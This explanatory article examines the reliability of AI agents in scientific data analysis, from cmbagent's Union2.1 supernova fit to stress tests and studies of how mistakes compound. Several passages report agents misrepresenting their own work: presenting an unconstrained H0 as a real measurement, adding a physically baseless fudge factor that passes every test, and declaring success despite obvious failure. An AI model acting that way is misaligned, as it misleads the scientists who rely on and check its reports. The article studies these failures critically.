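# Reliability of AI agents that carry out scientific data analysis from download to statistical fit

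## What an AI agent does between a dataset and a reported measurement

An AI agent is a language model that plans, writes and runs code, reads the output and decides the next step itself. In scientific data analysis, a person can now give an agent one written request and get back measured values with uncertainties. To produce them, the agent works through a pipeline, a series of steps from raw data to reported result in which each step uses the output of the one before. The agent fetches a file, reads it, writes a statistical model, fits the model to the data and summarises the fit.

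A mistake at any step carries into the later ones. Some mistakes stop the program with an error message, and the agent can then try to repair them. Others are silent errors, which raise no message and leave a plausible result. In *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, a survey of agents for data work, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a task can finish with a believable answer that rests on a false assumption. They add that even when an error message appears, it often reflects a late symptom and gives little hint of which step caused it.

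### The task: 580 supernovae and two numbers

A standard exercise in cosmology shows how this happens. Type Ia supernovae are exploding white dwarf stars that all reach nearly the same peak luminosity, so fainter ones are farther away. Expanding space stretches their light on its way to Earth, and the redshift, z, is the fractional increase in wavelength. At z = 1, the wavelength and the distances between galaxies have both doubled since the light was emitted. The distances and redshifts of many supernovae together show how fast the universe expanded at different times.

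In the simplest model, two numbers determine the curve. H0, the Hubble constant, is today's expansion rate in kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years). ΩΛ is the share of today's energy density that is dark energy, which makes the expansion speed up.

The data are public. According to the Supernova Cosmology Project's *Introduction to the SCP Union2.1 Compilation*, the Union2.1 collection brings together 833 supernovae from 19 datasets, and 580 of them pass the quality cuts. The distance table has one row per supernova, with its name, redshift, distance modulus and distance-modulus error, and the probability that its host galaxy has a low mass. The distance modulus μ expresses distance on the astronomers' logarithmic brightness scale, on which larger numbers mean fainter objects:

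μ = 5 log₁₀(d_L / 10 pc)

Here pc stands for parsec, and d_L is the luminosity distance, defined so that brightness falls with its square. In a flat universe, one whose space has no overall curvature, matter makes up whatever share dark energy does not, and

d_L = (1 + z) · (c / H0) · ∫₀ᶻ dz′ / √[(1 − ΩΛ)(1 + z′)³ + ΩΛ]

where c is the speed of light. With H0 = 70 and ΩΛ = 0.7, a supernova at z = 0.5 has μ = 42.26. Without dark energy μ would be 41.86, and the supernova would look a little over 40 per cent brighter. Single supernovae scatter around the best-fit curve by roughly 0.2 magnitudes, so one of them proves little, but several hundred determine ΩΛ well.

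Raising H0 from 70 to 74 lowers μ by 0.12 at every redshift, and a small change in the assumed luminosity of the supernovae has the same effect. A fit to the data cannot separate the two effects, a problem called a degeneracy. In *The Hubble Space Telescope Cluster Supernova Survey*, the paper behind Union2.1, Suzuki, Rubin and colleagues (2011) fitted the supernovae's absolute magnitude together with the cosmology and quoted it for H0 = 70. The zero point of the distances is therefore a convention, and no fit to the table alone can measure H0 without distances from another source. *The Pantheon+ Analysis*, a later study of 1550 supernovae, reports a matter share of 0.334 ± 0.018 from supernovae alone, but its H0 of 73.5 ± 1.1 depends on adding distances to host galaxies from Cepheids, a class of pulsating star.

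### The fit

The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for given parameter values, as a function of those values. If the errors on the distance moduli are independent and Gaussian, its logarithm is

ln L(H0, ΩΛ) = −½ Σᵢ [μᵢ − μ(zᵢ; H0, ΩΛ)]² / σᵢ² + constant

The sum runs over the 580 supernovae, and σᵢ is the error on each distance modulus. Without the factor of −½, the sum is the chi-square, the usual measure of how poorly a curve fits the data.

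The prior is the probability of the parameter values before the analyst sees the data. An analyst with no strong view might treat all values of H0 between 50 and 90 as equally probable, and all values of ΩΛ between 0 and 1. The posterior is the probability of the parameter values given the data, and is proportional to the likelihood times the prior.

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, draws samples from the posterior by a guided random walk. In its simplest form, the program starts from one pair of values and proposes a nearby pair. It moves to the new pair if the posterior is higher there. If the posterior is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one, and otherwise it stays and counts the old pair again. Over a long walk, the program visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The mean and spread of the visited values give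 a constraint, which is a parameter value with its uncertainty. Analysts discard the early part of the walk because it still depends on the starting point. They also use numbers called convergence diagnostics to check whether the walks, or chains, have settled on one distribution.

The formula above treats the 580 errors as unrelated, but supernovae observed with the same instrument, for example, share its calibration error. A fuller likelihood replaces the separate σᵢ with a covariance matrix, a table of the measurement variances and the errors that data points share. The Supernova Cosmology Project publishes these matrices in separate files from the distance table.

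Using supernovae alone and assuming a flat universe, Suzuki and colleagues found a matter share of 0.277 with an uncertainty of about 0.02 when they counted only statistical errors. When they included systematic errors, such as those of calibration, the value became 0.295 (ΩΛ = 0.705) and the uncertainty about 0.04. An agent that downloads only the distance table will therefore tend to omit the systematic errors and report an error bar about half as wide as it should be, with no sign of a problem in the run.

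### cmbagent and its plan

In *Open Source Planning & Control System with Language Agents for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) gave this task to cmbagent, a system of about 30 language-model agents that works without human help once it has the request. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for this run. In the talk *Agents for Scientific Discovery*, Bolliet, the system's lead developer, traces the choice of task to discussions around a 2024 article by Bruce Bassett on generative AI's attempts to learn cosmology. Xu and colleagues write that such a result was hardly possible a year earlier, even with a human guiding the model.

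In their request, Xu and colleagues linked to the distance table, described its columns and asked for a fit of H0 and ΩΛ in a flat universe using a fast MCMC code. They also asked for plots, the mean and uncertainty of each parameter, a comment on the results and a separate timing test, all on a laptop and within a few minutes.

cmbagent starts with a planning phase. An agent with the role of planner proposes a list of steps, each with a sub-task, a set of actions and an agent in charge. A plan reviewer criticises the list and the planner revises it, for as many rounds as the user has set. For the supernova task they arrived at six steps, five for an "engineer" agent that writes code and the last for a "researcher" agent that interprets.

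1. **Download and parse.** The engineer fetches the table, removes missing values, looks for outliers and decides whether the host-mass column should enter the analysis, perhaps as a weight or to pick a subsample. The right decision is to leave the column alone, because Suzuki and colleagues had already built a host-mass correction into the distance moduli. They had also already rejected outliers.
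2. **Model and likelihood.** The engineer codes the distance formula and the likelihood, then chooses priors and justifies them.
3. **Timing test.** The engineer compares several MCMC programs on the laptop's eight threads and runs a short chain to estimate how long convergence will take.
4. **Full MCMC.** The engineer runs the chosen program, discards the early samples, checks convergence and saves the rest.
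5. **Plots and summary.** The engineer plots the posterior and the best-fit curve, reports means and uncertainties, and computes a measure of fit such as the reduced chi-square, which is the chi-square per degree of freedom and should be near one. For Union2.1 a value near one is weak evidence, since Suzuki and colleagues had widened the errors of each sample until its own reduced chi-square came to one.
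6. **Commentary.** The researcher interprets the values and discusses any tension between the fitted H0 and those from the cosmic microwave background and from local distance measurements.

The last step contains a physics error that later code could not fix. Supernova distances with a conventional zero point cannot determine H0, so they give no value to compare with other measurements. The human request had named H0 as a parameter to fit, the planner turned that into a comparison with rival measurements, and the instruction remained after the plan reviewer's criticism.

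### From one step to the next

In the control phase, a controller agent assigns the steps. When the engineer has written code, a formatting agent tidies it and an executor runs it on the local machine. Another agent reads the printed output and decides what happens next. If the code failed, the engineer usually gets suggestions and another attempt. If a Python package is missing, an installer agent adds it. After a set number of failures, the session ends. If the code ran, control typically returns to the controller, which starts the next step.

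At the end of each step the system resets the agents and wipes the chat history, which roughly halves the cost. It carries over the final code of the earlier steps, the messages from running that code, and whatever the researcher wrote. If the engineer hesitated over the host-mass column in step 1 before making a choice, the agents in step 5 can see the choice in the code, but they can see that the engineer hesitated only if the code's comments or printed output recorded it.

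The system's weak point is its rule for moving to the next step. Bolliet's diagram has the engineer and executor looping "until success", but success means only that the code finished, not that the result is right. Suppose the engineer writes (1 + z′)² instead of (1 + z′)³ in the distance formula. The code still runs. If the true value of ΩΛ is 0.7, the fit settles near 0.5, and its curve stays within about 0.05 magnitudes of the correct one out to redshift 1, a difference much smaller than the scatter of individual supernovae. The chains converge and the plot looks good, so the controller starts the next step.

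The analyst could catch this slip by fitting simulated data with known parameters and checking whether the code returns them, as long as the simulation does not reuse the faulty formula. The six-step plan does not include this check, called a parameter recovery test. It also does not include blinding, which means hiding the final result until the method is fixed, although Suzuki and colleagues had used blinding on the same supernovae.

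### What "solved" rested on

Xu and colleagues report that cmbagent solved the task on its first run. Their evidence is a completed session, a plot of the 580 distances with a fitted curve, a contour plot of H0 and ΩΛ, a video of the session and the full log in a notebook. The log and the saved plan are part of a provenance record (the stored data versions, code, settings, random seeds and logs behind a result), and a sceptical reader can work through them. But Xu and colleagues give no fitted value for either parameter in the text. They also don't compare the output with a reference result (a trusted value, either published or computed separately), though the paper that supplied the data contains one.

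Xu and colleagues ran the supernova fit once and did not score it, but they tested cmbagent more strictly elsewhere in the same paper. They gave one of its agents 14 problems with the cosmology code CAMB, with ten attempts at each, and scored the whole system on a set of programming exercises, where planning raised the success rate from 66 to 78 per cent.

Their verdict was probably right about ΩΛ and wrong about H0. *Plausible but Wrong* (Rawat and Flek, 2026) later gave cmbagent nearly the same request as part of a wider stress test. The agent's ΩΛ was close to the published value, and it presented its H0 as a genuine measurement.

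cmbagent is by now a piece of history. An astronomer in late 2026 is more likely to use a general coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex, as Ciuca (2026) does, with a project memory file, a plan, tests and a notebook to follow the work. Such agents choose and revise their steps as results come in, and can carry a project through many sessions; some systems, like JFC in particle physics, add agents that review the work. cmbagent's own first author has moved towards looser designs too: Xu and Borrett (2026), in *Beyond AI as Assistants*, describe a virtual laboratory of agents that explored public telescope data with no set objective, and they call for robust review of what it produces.

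Tests help, but if they check the wrong thing, passing them is no better evidence of a correct analysis than a run that finishes without errors. In *Can an AI physicist write correct code without understanding the physics?*, Nguyen (2026) supervised Claude-based coding agents over 57 sessions as they built a cosmology module. The agents fixed most bugs on their own, but they also added a fudge factor with no physical basis, and it passed every test.

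## One agent system tested on eighteen astrophysics tasks

Rawat and Flek stress-tested cmbagent by running it repeatedly on 18 tasks and comparing its output with reference results. Fourteen tasks require computing a curve with a known answer, and four require a full statistical analysis of real data. Rawat and Flek did not test cmbagent's interactive mode, in which a person corrects the work at each step, so their results apply only to the system working alone.

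### Fourteen curves with known answers

The 14 computing tasks use CAMB, a program that takes cosmological parameters and computes the statistics of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light telescopes can see. A typical output is a power spectrum, a curve showing how strongly that light varies at each angular scale. The tasks come from cmbagent's own benchmark. The first six need a single call to CAMB, and the hardest need several calls and further arithmetic on the results.

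Three systems attempted every task ten times, for a total of 420 runs. The first was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which had to write working Python in a single reply. The second was cmbagent in its "one-shot" mode, which skips the planning phase but lets the engineer agent run its code and revise it for up to 50 rounds. The third was the same setup with an added agent that looks things up in CAMB's documentation.

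A run scores zero unless it leaves a file of the right shape, with at least two columns of numbers and at least 95 per cent of the reference curve's range and number of points. Otherwise

score = parameter accuracy × numerical accuracy

where both factors lie between 0 and 1. For parameter accuracy, a script reads the CAMB settings from the agent's code without running it and averages their relative errors. The settings that affect the whole spectrum, such as H0 and the density of dark matter, have the most weight, and a missing setting counts as entirely wrong. For numerical accuracy, another calculation compares the agent's curve with the reference. Half of this mark is a concordance coefficient, which falls when the curves differ in shape, scale or offset. The rest depends on the typical size of the errors and on their size as a percentage. Because the score is a product, a run with perfect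 settings and a worthless curve gets nothing.

Rawat and Flek also sorted the runs into four classes:

- **Code failure:** the run left no valid file.
- **Wrong parameters:** the file is valid, but parameter accuracy is below 0.5.
- **Wrong computation:** the settings pass, but numerical accuracy is below 0.5.
- **Correct:** both accuracies are at least 0.5.

The standard for "correct" is lenient here. A curve 10 per cent too high at every point would have a numerical accuracy of about 0.95, though cosmologists measure these spectra to much better than 10 per cent.

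| System | Runs with valid output | Parameter accuracy | Numerical accuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 9% | – | – | about 0 |
| cmbagent without documentation | 62% | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| cmbagent with documentation | 96% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Rawat and Flek state in their abstract, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that documentation produced a roughly sixfold gain, from about 0 to 0.85. The roughly sixfold gain is actually the increase from 0.15 to 0.85.

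The middle row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who relies on error messages. Without documentation, about 47 per cent of cmbagent's runs ended in a wrong computation. Only 62 per cent left a valid file, so roughly three out of four valid files held a wrong curve. GPT-4o-mini alone failed visibly in 91 per cent of its runs, leaving no usable output. Letting the system run and repair its code removed many of these visible failures but mostly replaced them with wrong curves.

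Documentation alone may not explain the jump to 0.85. Rawat and Flek write that all three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, but they also write that they used cmbagent in its default configuration, and they refer readers to its code repository for the model behind each agent. When Xu and colleagues tested the documentation agent on the benchmark, it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. If it did so here too, part of the gain came from the model. Documentation clearly matters as well, since in that earlier test Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the last three problems every time without it and did much better with it.

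### Two errors that documentation did not prevent

With documentation, cmbagent averaged 0.85, and most of its errors were on two tasks. It scored 0.09 on task 10 and 0.02 on task 14, so its average on the other twelve was about 0.98.

In Task 10, the agent has to combine several spectra. By default, CAMB multiplies each value of a spectrum by ℓ(ℓ + 1)/2π, where ℓ labels the angular scale and is larger for smaller angles. Most runs omitted the option raw_cl=True, which turns this multiplication off. The factor is close to 1 at ℓ = 2 but reaches about 10⁵ near ℓ = 800, which is consistent with the error of about that size that Rawat and Flek found. Cosmologists use both forms of the spectrum, so the wrong curve would not look strange on a plot. All the runs also left out the contribution of gravitational waves to the B-modes, a swirling pattern in the light's polarisation.

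Task 14 concerns delensing, which partly removes the distortion that the gravity of intervening matter causes in the microwave background. Delensing works better at some angular scales than at others. The agent calculated the delensing efficiency correctly at each scale, but then averaged the whole curve into one number. A constant has no correlation with a varying curve, so the concordance coefficient fell to about zero.

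CAMB's documentation explains how to call the program but, as Rawat and Flek point out, does not specify the units or later processing for these two quantities. The agent had to choose, and it made the same wrong decision in run after run. Because the runs agreed with each other, at least on the missing B-modes, checking them against one another would not have revealed that error. Comparison with a reference curve exposed the errors, and for raw_cl a rough estimate of the expected size could also have done so.

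### Four analyses of real data

For the rest of the study, cmbagent used its full planning and control system. Rawat and Flek allowed five runs per task and up to five retries at each sub-step. The retries mostly dealt with software incompatibilities such as outdated function calls, the most common failure across these tasks.

The four analyses have no reference curve, so a recovery score compares each reported parameter with a published value:

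r = max(0, 1 − |reported − published| / 3σ)

Here σ is the uncertainty of the published value. A perfect match scores 1, and anything three or more σ away scores 0. The task's score is the average over its parameters and its completed runs.

| Task | Completed runs | Recovery score | Reported values | Problems the agent did not flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supernovae | 4 of 5 | 0.97 | ΩΛ = 0.722 (published: 0.72 ± 0.02); H0 = 69.99 ± 0.34 in the run shown | H0 is no measurement; broken limit on running time |
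| Rotation of NGC 3198 | 5 of 5 | 0.05 | Halo mass from 10^10.0 to 10^12.9 suns (published: 10^11.97) | Impossible halo shapes |
| Exoplanet masses and radii | 5 of 5 | 0.73 | Small-planet slope near 0.60 (published: 0.67 ± 0.05); the rest varied | Conflicting models; a parameter stuck at its limit |
| Gravitational lenses | 1 of 5 | 0.00 | Speed ratio of 1.05 (published: 1.019 ± 0.008) | Systematic offset |

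The score leaves out failed runs and the agent's error bars. If the missing supernova run counted as zero, that task's score would drop from 0.97 to about 0.78. The reference for ΩΛ matches the value that Suzuki and colleagues found with statistical errors only. Similarly, cmbagent's uncertainty of 0.019 leaves out systematic errors, but this omission did not lower its score.

NGC 3198 is a spiral galaxy whose outer parts rotate faster than its visible matter can explain. The agent was asked to add a dark matter halo with a standard density profile and fit the halo's mass and its concentration, which describes how strongly the mass gathers towards the centre. A heavy, diffuse halo and a lighter, compact one can produce similar rotation over the observed range, so the data constrain the two numbers poorly.

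No run came within 5σ of the published mass. The published concentration is 6.8 ± 2.0. Two runs returned very heavy halos with concentrations below 2, which Rawat and Flek regard as unphysical, and another returned a concentration near 30, at the upper limit of its prior. One run's output included a note that its contours were elongated, but no run's output included a warning about its values.

Rawat and Flek attribute the failure to the degeneracy, but that can hardly be the whole explanation. If the data barely determine the mass, a correct fit should give a wide posterior, but one run gave a log mass of 12.90 with an uncertainty of about 0.06, six σ from the published value. Five correct fits of the same model to the same table, with the same priors, should also agree, even if the data are poor. The masses differed by a factor of several hundred, which points to differences or mistakes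 in the code, the priors or the sampling. Comparing the five runs would have revealed this spread immediately.

Planet radius grows steadily with mass up to a break, at about 127 Earth masses in the published fit, and hardly changes above it. cmbagent had to find the break and the slope on each side of it, while allowing for measurement error, natural scatter and the swelling of hot planets.

The slope for smaller planets was stable across the four runs that Rawat and Flek describe. For larger planets, the published slope is −0.06 ± 0.07. Two runs gave a slope near zero and a break close to the published one, although one of them had its scatter parameter stuck at the edge of the allowed range. A third gave a slope of 0.37 and a break at 203 Earth masses, both more than four σ from the published values. The fourth gave the logarithm of the break mass as 4.94, which Rawat and Flek set aside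 as being on an inconsistent scale. As a natural logarithm, 4.94 corresponds to about 140 Earth masses, less than one σ from the published break, so the run's break may well have been correct, with only its units unclear.

The score of 0.73 is also hard to reproduce. For the three runs with complete figures, the formula gives an average of about 0.54, and a perfect fourth run would raise it only to 0.65. The results table lists five completed runs, but the text describes four.

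When one galaxy lies in front of another, its gravity can bend the light of the farther one into a ring. Astronomers can use the size of the ring to estimate how fast the stars in the nearer galaxy move, then check the estimate against speeds they measure directly. In the only completed run, the lensing estimates were about 5 per cent too high on average, compared with 1.9 per cent in the published analysis. The model was correct and the individual values were plausible, but the run scored zero because the published ratio is so precise that a 3 per cent difference amounts to four σ.

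The completed lens run is a better example of a silent error than the other four, which Rawat and Flek say failed silently because they left no figures and no diagnosis. An empty folder is hard to mistake for a result, but a reader without the published ratio would have no reason to doubt the completed run.

### Why the supernovae cannot give H0

The supernova request asks for H0 and ΩΛ together, as a careless scientist might, because Rawat and Flek wanted to see whether the agent would object that the data cannot determine H0. The agent did not raise that objection in any of the four completed runs.

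The reason lies in how astronomers obtain a distance modulus. A telescope measures the apparent magnitude m, the brightness as seen from Earth. The distance modulus is m − M, where M is the absolute magnitude, the brightness the supernova would have at a standard distance of 10 parsecs. With I(z) for the integral in the distance formula, which depends on ΩΛ but not on H0, the prediction for m is

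m = 5 log₁₀[(1 + z) · I(z)] + (M − 5 log₁₀ H0) + constant

M and H0 appear only together, in the second bracket, which is the same for every supernova. Supernovae alone therefore constrain neither quantity, as the derivation in *Supernovae as cosmological probes* (2015) shows. The usual remedy is to set H0 to a reasonable value, such as 70, and fit M. *Union Through UNITY* (2023), the analysis behind the successor to Union2.1, instead replaces the pair with one parameter, M − 5 log₁₀(H0/70).

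The exchange rate between the two is exact. Del Valle Mazo, Romano and Carvajal Quintero (2019), in *Combining gravitational and electromagnetic waves observations to investigate local structure*, write it as

M_a = M_b + 5 log₁₀(H_a / H_b)

Suppose someone adds 0.1 to all 580 distance moduli in the table. The best-fit H0 drops from 70 to 70 × 10^(−0.02), or 66.8. The predicted curve also rises by 0.1, so the gap between curve and data stays the same for every supernova, and chi-square and ΩΛ do not change. Neither a plot of the fit nor a convergence diagnostic can show whether the original or the shifted table has the right zero point.

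cmbagent's H0 of 69.99 ± 0.34 is too precise to simply reflect the flat prior between 50 and 90, which is how Rawat and Flek explain it. The prior is centered on 70, but its standard deviation is 11.5, more than 30 times the uncertainty the agent reported. Something in the likelihood must have constrained H0 very tightly.

The fitted H0 of 70 came from the zero point of the table. Suzuki and colleagues quote an absolute magnitude of −19.32 for H0 = 70, and distance moduli computed with it depend on that value, so a fit that uses them unchanged returns 70. The error bar is small because the fit averages over 580 supernovae. They scatter by about 0.2 magnitudes, so the average offset is uncertain by 0.2/√580, or 0.008 magnitudes, which translates into about 0.3 in H0.

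Other fits to the same table agree. *Dynamic Dark Energy Equation of State (EoS) and Hubble Constant analysis* (2019) fixed H0 at several values and let a magnitude offset vary. The offset was near zero for H0 = 70 and grew for 67.4 and 73.5. Zaninetti (2021), in *Sparse formulae for the distance modulus in cosmology*, also reports a fitted H0 from Union2.1, using a slightly more general model of dark energy. The value, 70.02 ± 0.35, is almost exactly the agent's result.

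Rawat and Flek are right that the agent's H0 is not a measurement, but attributing the value to the prior would lead an analyst to the wrong check. If the prior were responsible, changing its range to 60 to 100 would move H0 towards 80. With this table, H0 would stay at 70, and the analyst might conclude that the data support that value. The useful check is to add a free offset to the model. The posterior for H0 then spreads to the limits of the priors, while ΩΛ does not change.

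They are wrong to say that all the runs departed from the task by adding H0 as an unauthorised free parameter. The request printed in their appendix was for a fit "with two free parameters", H0 and ΩΛ, and for the mean and uncertainty of each. Leaving H0 free was also the right choice for estimating ΩΛ, because H0 then absorbs any error in the common offset, as M does in Suzuki and colleagues' fit. Fixing H0 at 70 would have made the uncertainty on ΩΛ too small. The agent's mistake was to present H0 in the write-up as just as reliable as ΩΛ.

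That mistake could distort the next step, because the plan that cmbagent made for Xu and colleagues included comparing its H0 with measurements from the early universe and from nearby galaxies. Those measurements disagree, and Zaninetti quotes 67.4 ± 0.5 for the first and 74.03 ± 1.42 for the second. Taken at face value, cmbagent's number differs from the early-universe one by more than four standard deviations and from the nearby one by almost three. An agent that followed the plan could report a serious conflict with the microwave background based on a value that Suzuki and colleagues had picked for convenience.

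The problem remains even when astronomers know the distances to some host galaxies independently. *ECH0EZ* (2026), a recent measurement that relies on such distances, notes that H0 is entirely degenerate with any constant magnitude offset between the supernovae in those galaxies and more distant supernovae. The analysis assumes that this offset is zero, and its plots show the offset that any other value of H0 would require. An agent could add a similar statement to its report with almost no extra work.

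### How far the results reach

The four analyses rest on 15 completed runs. The agent did not raise the problem in any of the four supernova runs, which is suggestive, but an agent that raised it half the time would still have a 1 in 16 chance of staying silent in all four. Rawat and Flek also used only one wording per task. They told the agent to comment on the supernova results but did not ask about limitations or which parameters the data can determine, so it is unclear whether one more sentence in the request would have prompted the agent to raise the problem. They did not test the download either, because the agent read the supernova table from a local disk.

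The choice of model is a bigger limitation by late 2026. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even when it came out, so the success rates on the 14 computing tasks are weak evidence about the agents that astronomers use now. A stronger model is more likely to know CAMB's options without looking them up, so the score of 0.15 without documentation will probably be the first to go out of date. Rawat and Flek do not name the model used for the four analyses, so it is hard to tell how much of the agent's silence about H0 came from a weak model and how much from a request for the number.

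## How a mistake in one step changes the final result

A run can contain a mistake and still report the right number. For example, cmbagent's H0 was unfounded, but this did not make its ΩΛ wrong. In another case, one missing option in CAMB changed a spectrum by a factor of about 100,000. Judging a result therefore requires knowing both how likely a run is to contain a mistake and how much a given mistake changes the answer.

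### The chance of a run without mistakes

Suppose a pipeline has n steps and the agent gets step i right with probability pᵢ. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

cmbagent's supernova plan had six steps. At 95 per cent per step, P is 0.95⁶, or 73.5 per cent, so more than one run in four contains a mistake. At 99 per cent per step, P is 94.1 per cent. Checking can achieve as much as a better agent: if checks catch and repair 80 per cent of the mistakes of the 95 per cent agent, its failure rate per step drops from 5 to 1 per cent and P is again 94.1 per cent.

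By the same formula, the longest task an agent can finish at a chosen success rate s is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy of each step (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*). For even odds of a flawless run, raising that accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent increases the limit from about 14 steps to about 69.

Real steps are not independent. If an agent misreads the request at the start, every later step may be based on that misreading. If an agent misreads 5 per cent of requests, gets all six steps wrong in those runs and makes no other mistakes, each step is right 95 per cent of the time and 95 per cent of runs are flawless. If mistakes never occur together, the same success rate per step makes only 70 per cent of runs flawless. A success rate of 95 per cent per step can therefore give anything between 70 and 95 per cent for the whole run, and the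 73.5 per cent for independent steps is close to the bottom of that range.

Multiplying the pᵢ gives the exact chance that every step is right, without assuming independence, if each pᵢ is the chance of getting step i right when all the earlier steps were right. Those rates are harder to measure, and they may differ between the start and the end of a long run.

### Evidence from long tasks

Sinha and colleagues used a repetitive task to test whether the rates stay constant. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single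 turns also fell as the runs went on.

To find out why models get worse over a long conversation, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect, but smaller models still got worse by turn 100, which suggests that the length of the text itself affects them. The large models also got worse when the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, and more errors led to a larger decline. They call this effect self-conditioning. Because it begins only after a first mistake, it makes a flawed run worse but does not lower the chance of a flawless one.

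Qwen3 models that reason at length before they answer did not show the effect, and deleting the old turns reduced it in models that answer directly. cmbagent wipes its chat history after each step, which should also help, though any mistake in the code it carries forward remains. Where an agent keeps its intermediate numbers may also matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports a related experiment in which extra text inserted into the conversation damaged a counter that the model wrote and reread at every step far more than it damaged the work within each step. An agent that stores such values in program variables or files does not have to copy them from its own earlier text.

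Evidence on more realistic work comes mostly from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) suggested that METR's data can be described by a constant chance of failure in each minute of human working time. The agent's success rate would then halve each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. Doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so 90 per cent would become 81 per cent.

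A constant failure rate also fixes the ratio between an agent's time horizons, the task lengths at which it reaches a given success rate. The 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the two were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own paper, reports that 80 per cent horizons are four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons across models, a steeper drop than a constant failure rate would produce.

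In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption that agents fail at a constant rate. New fits to the METR data, which let the failure rate vary with task length, had favoured a falling rate for every model. An agent that got through the early part of a task would then be less likely to fail later.

The fits do not prove that steps get safer as a task goes on, because tasks differ in difficulty. If half of all tasks are easy, with 99 per cent success per step, and half are hard, with 80 per cent, the average success rate is 60 per cent at six steps and 41 per cent at 20. A single curve fitted to these averages would show the failure rate per step falling, although it is constant within each task. The rate appears to fall because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by step 20, so almost all the remaining successes are easy tasks. Zhao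 (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves more generally that the failure rate can appear to fall along a METR-style curve even if it is constant, or rising, in every task.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent's failure rate stays constant, falls or rises during a task. If the rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is exactly as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, however much tasks differ in difficulty. The double success is less likely than the single one if the rate falls, and more likely if it rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the results for the five leading models suggested that the rate does not fall. In the newer release, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that humans had been timed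 on. The test also relies on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, such as that difficulty varies equally among short and long tasks.

A scientist who wants 99 per cent reliability can't tell from the METR data how long a task agents can handle. Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give task lengths that differ by a factor of 20. Longer chains of steps do still seem to cause trouble for the strongest models. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tested late-2026 models on building working 3D scenes in code, and the scores of GPT-6 Astra and of Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code fell to roughly a fifth of their short-task level at 13 steps. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in the Codex command-line tool, so the software around a model also affects the decline.

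### Mistakes that agents repair, and mistakes they keep

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly on web research questions, and used Claude to trace each failure back to the earliest error that caused it. That error typically arose 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the typical gap between it and the visible failure was two thirds of the run's length. In 72 per cent of the runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the end, but in 88 per cent of those runs no agent acted on it.

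Restarting from a saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that a restart would have repeated. Similarly, restarting cmbagent's last step would not have stopped it from comparing its H0 with rival measurements. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, saw a related problem in four attempts to have agents write a machine-learning paper from start to finish. Three attempts failed, and one recurring pattern was that agents declared success despite obvious failure.

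Studying only failed runs exaggerates how often a mistake ruins the final result, because it leaves out the mistakes that agents repaired in time. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined both successful and unsuccessful runs of agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Of 1,403 errors, the agents repaired 725, or 52 per cent, without help, often within a few steps. At that repair rate, a six-step pipeline with 95 per cent success per step would end without an unrepaired mistake 86 per cent of the time.

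Data analysis probably gives an agent fewer chances to notice and repair a mistake than filling in a web form does. An agent that types a city into the wrong box can see the error in the next screenshot, but a wrong exponent in analysis code can still produce a plausible plot. Repair rates also vary within a run. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of agents that use scientific tools, measured how often a model's next action after a mistake was correct. For Claude Sonnet 4, this rate fell from 57 per cent around steps 6 and 7 to 9 per cent around steps 8 and 9.

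Duan and colleagues also report that repairing errors helps agents complete the whole task. Part of that link may arise because harder tasks produce errors that are harder to repair and are also more likely to fail.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how a mistake in an agent's first tool call affects its final answer. Each agent did the same task twice, and in one of the two runs a program changed one detail of that call, such as London to Manchester. The changed call was still valid, so its form did not reveal the mistake. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent, which means the number of correct answers fell by almost half. When three language models graded the same answers against short task descriptions, the measured rise was only 2.5 points. The agents were older models with simulated tools, so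 the size of the effect may be different for current ones.

In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) took 141 failed attempts at questions about proteins, replaced false claims in the agent's reasoning with corrected ones, and let the agent continue from there. This corrected the final answer in 46 per cent of the attempts, but in only 36 per cent of those that had failed because of a false fact. These figures may overstate how much the corrections helped, because Feng and colleagues tried different corrections until one worked or the budget ran out, and a rerun can succeed by luck.

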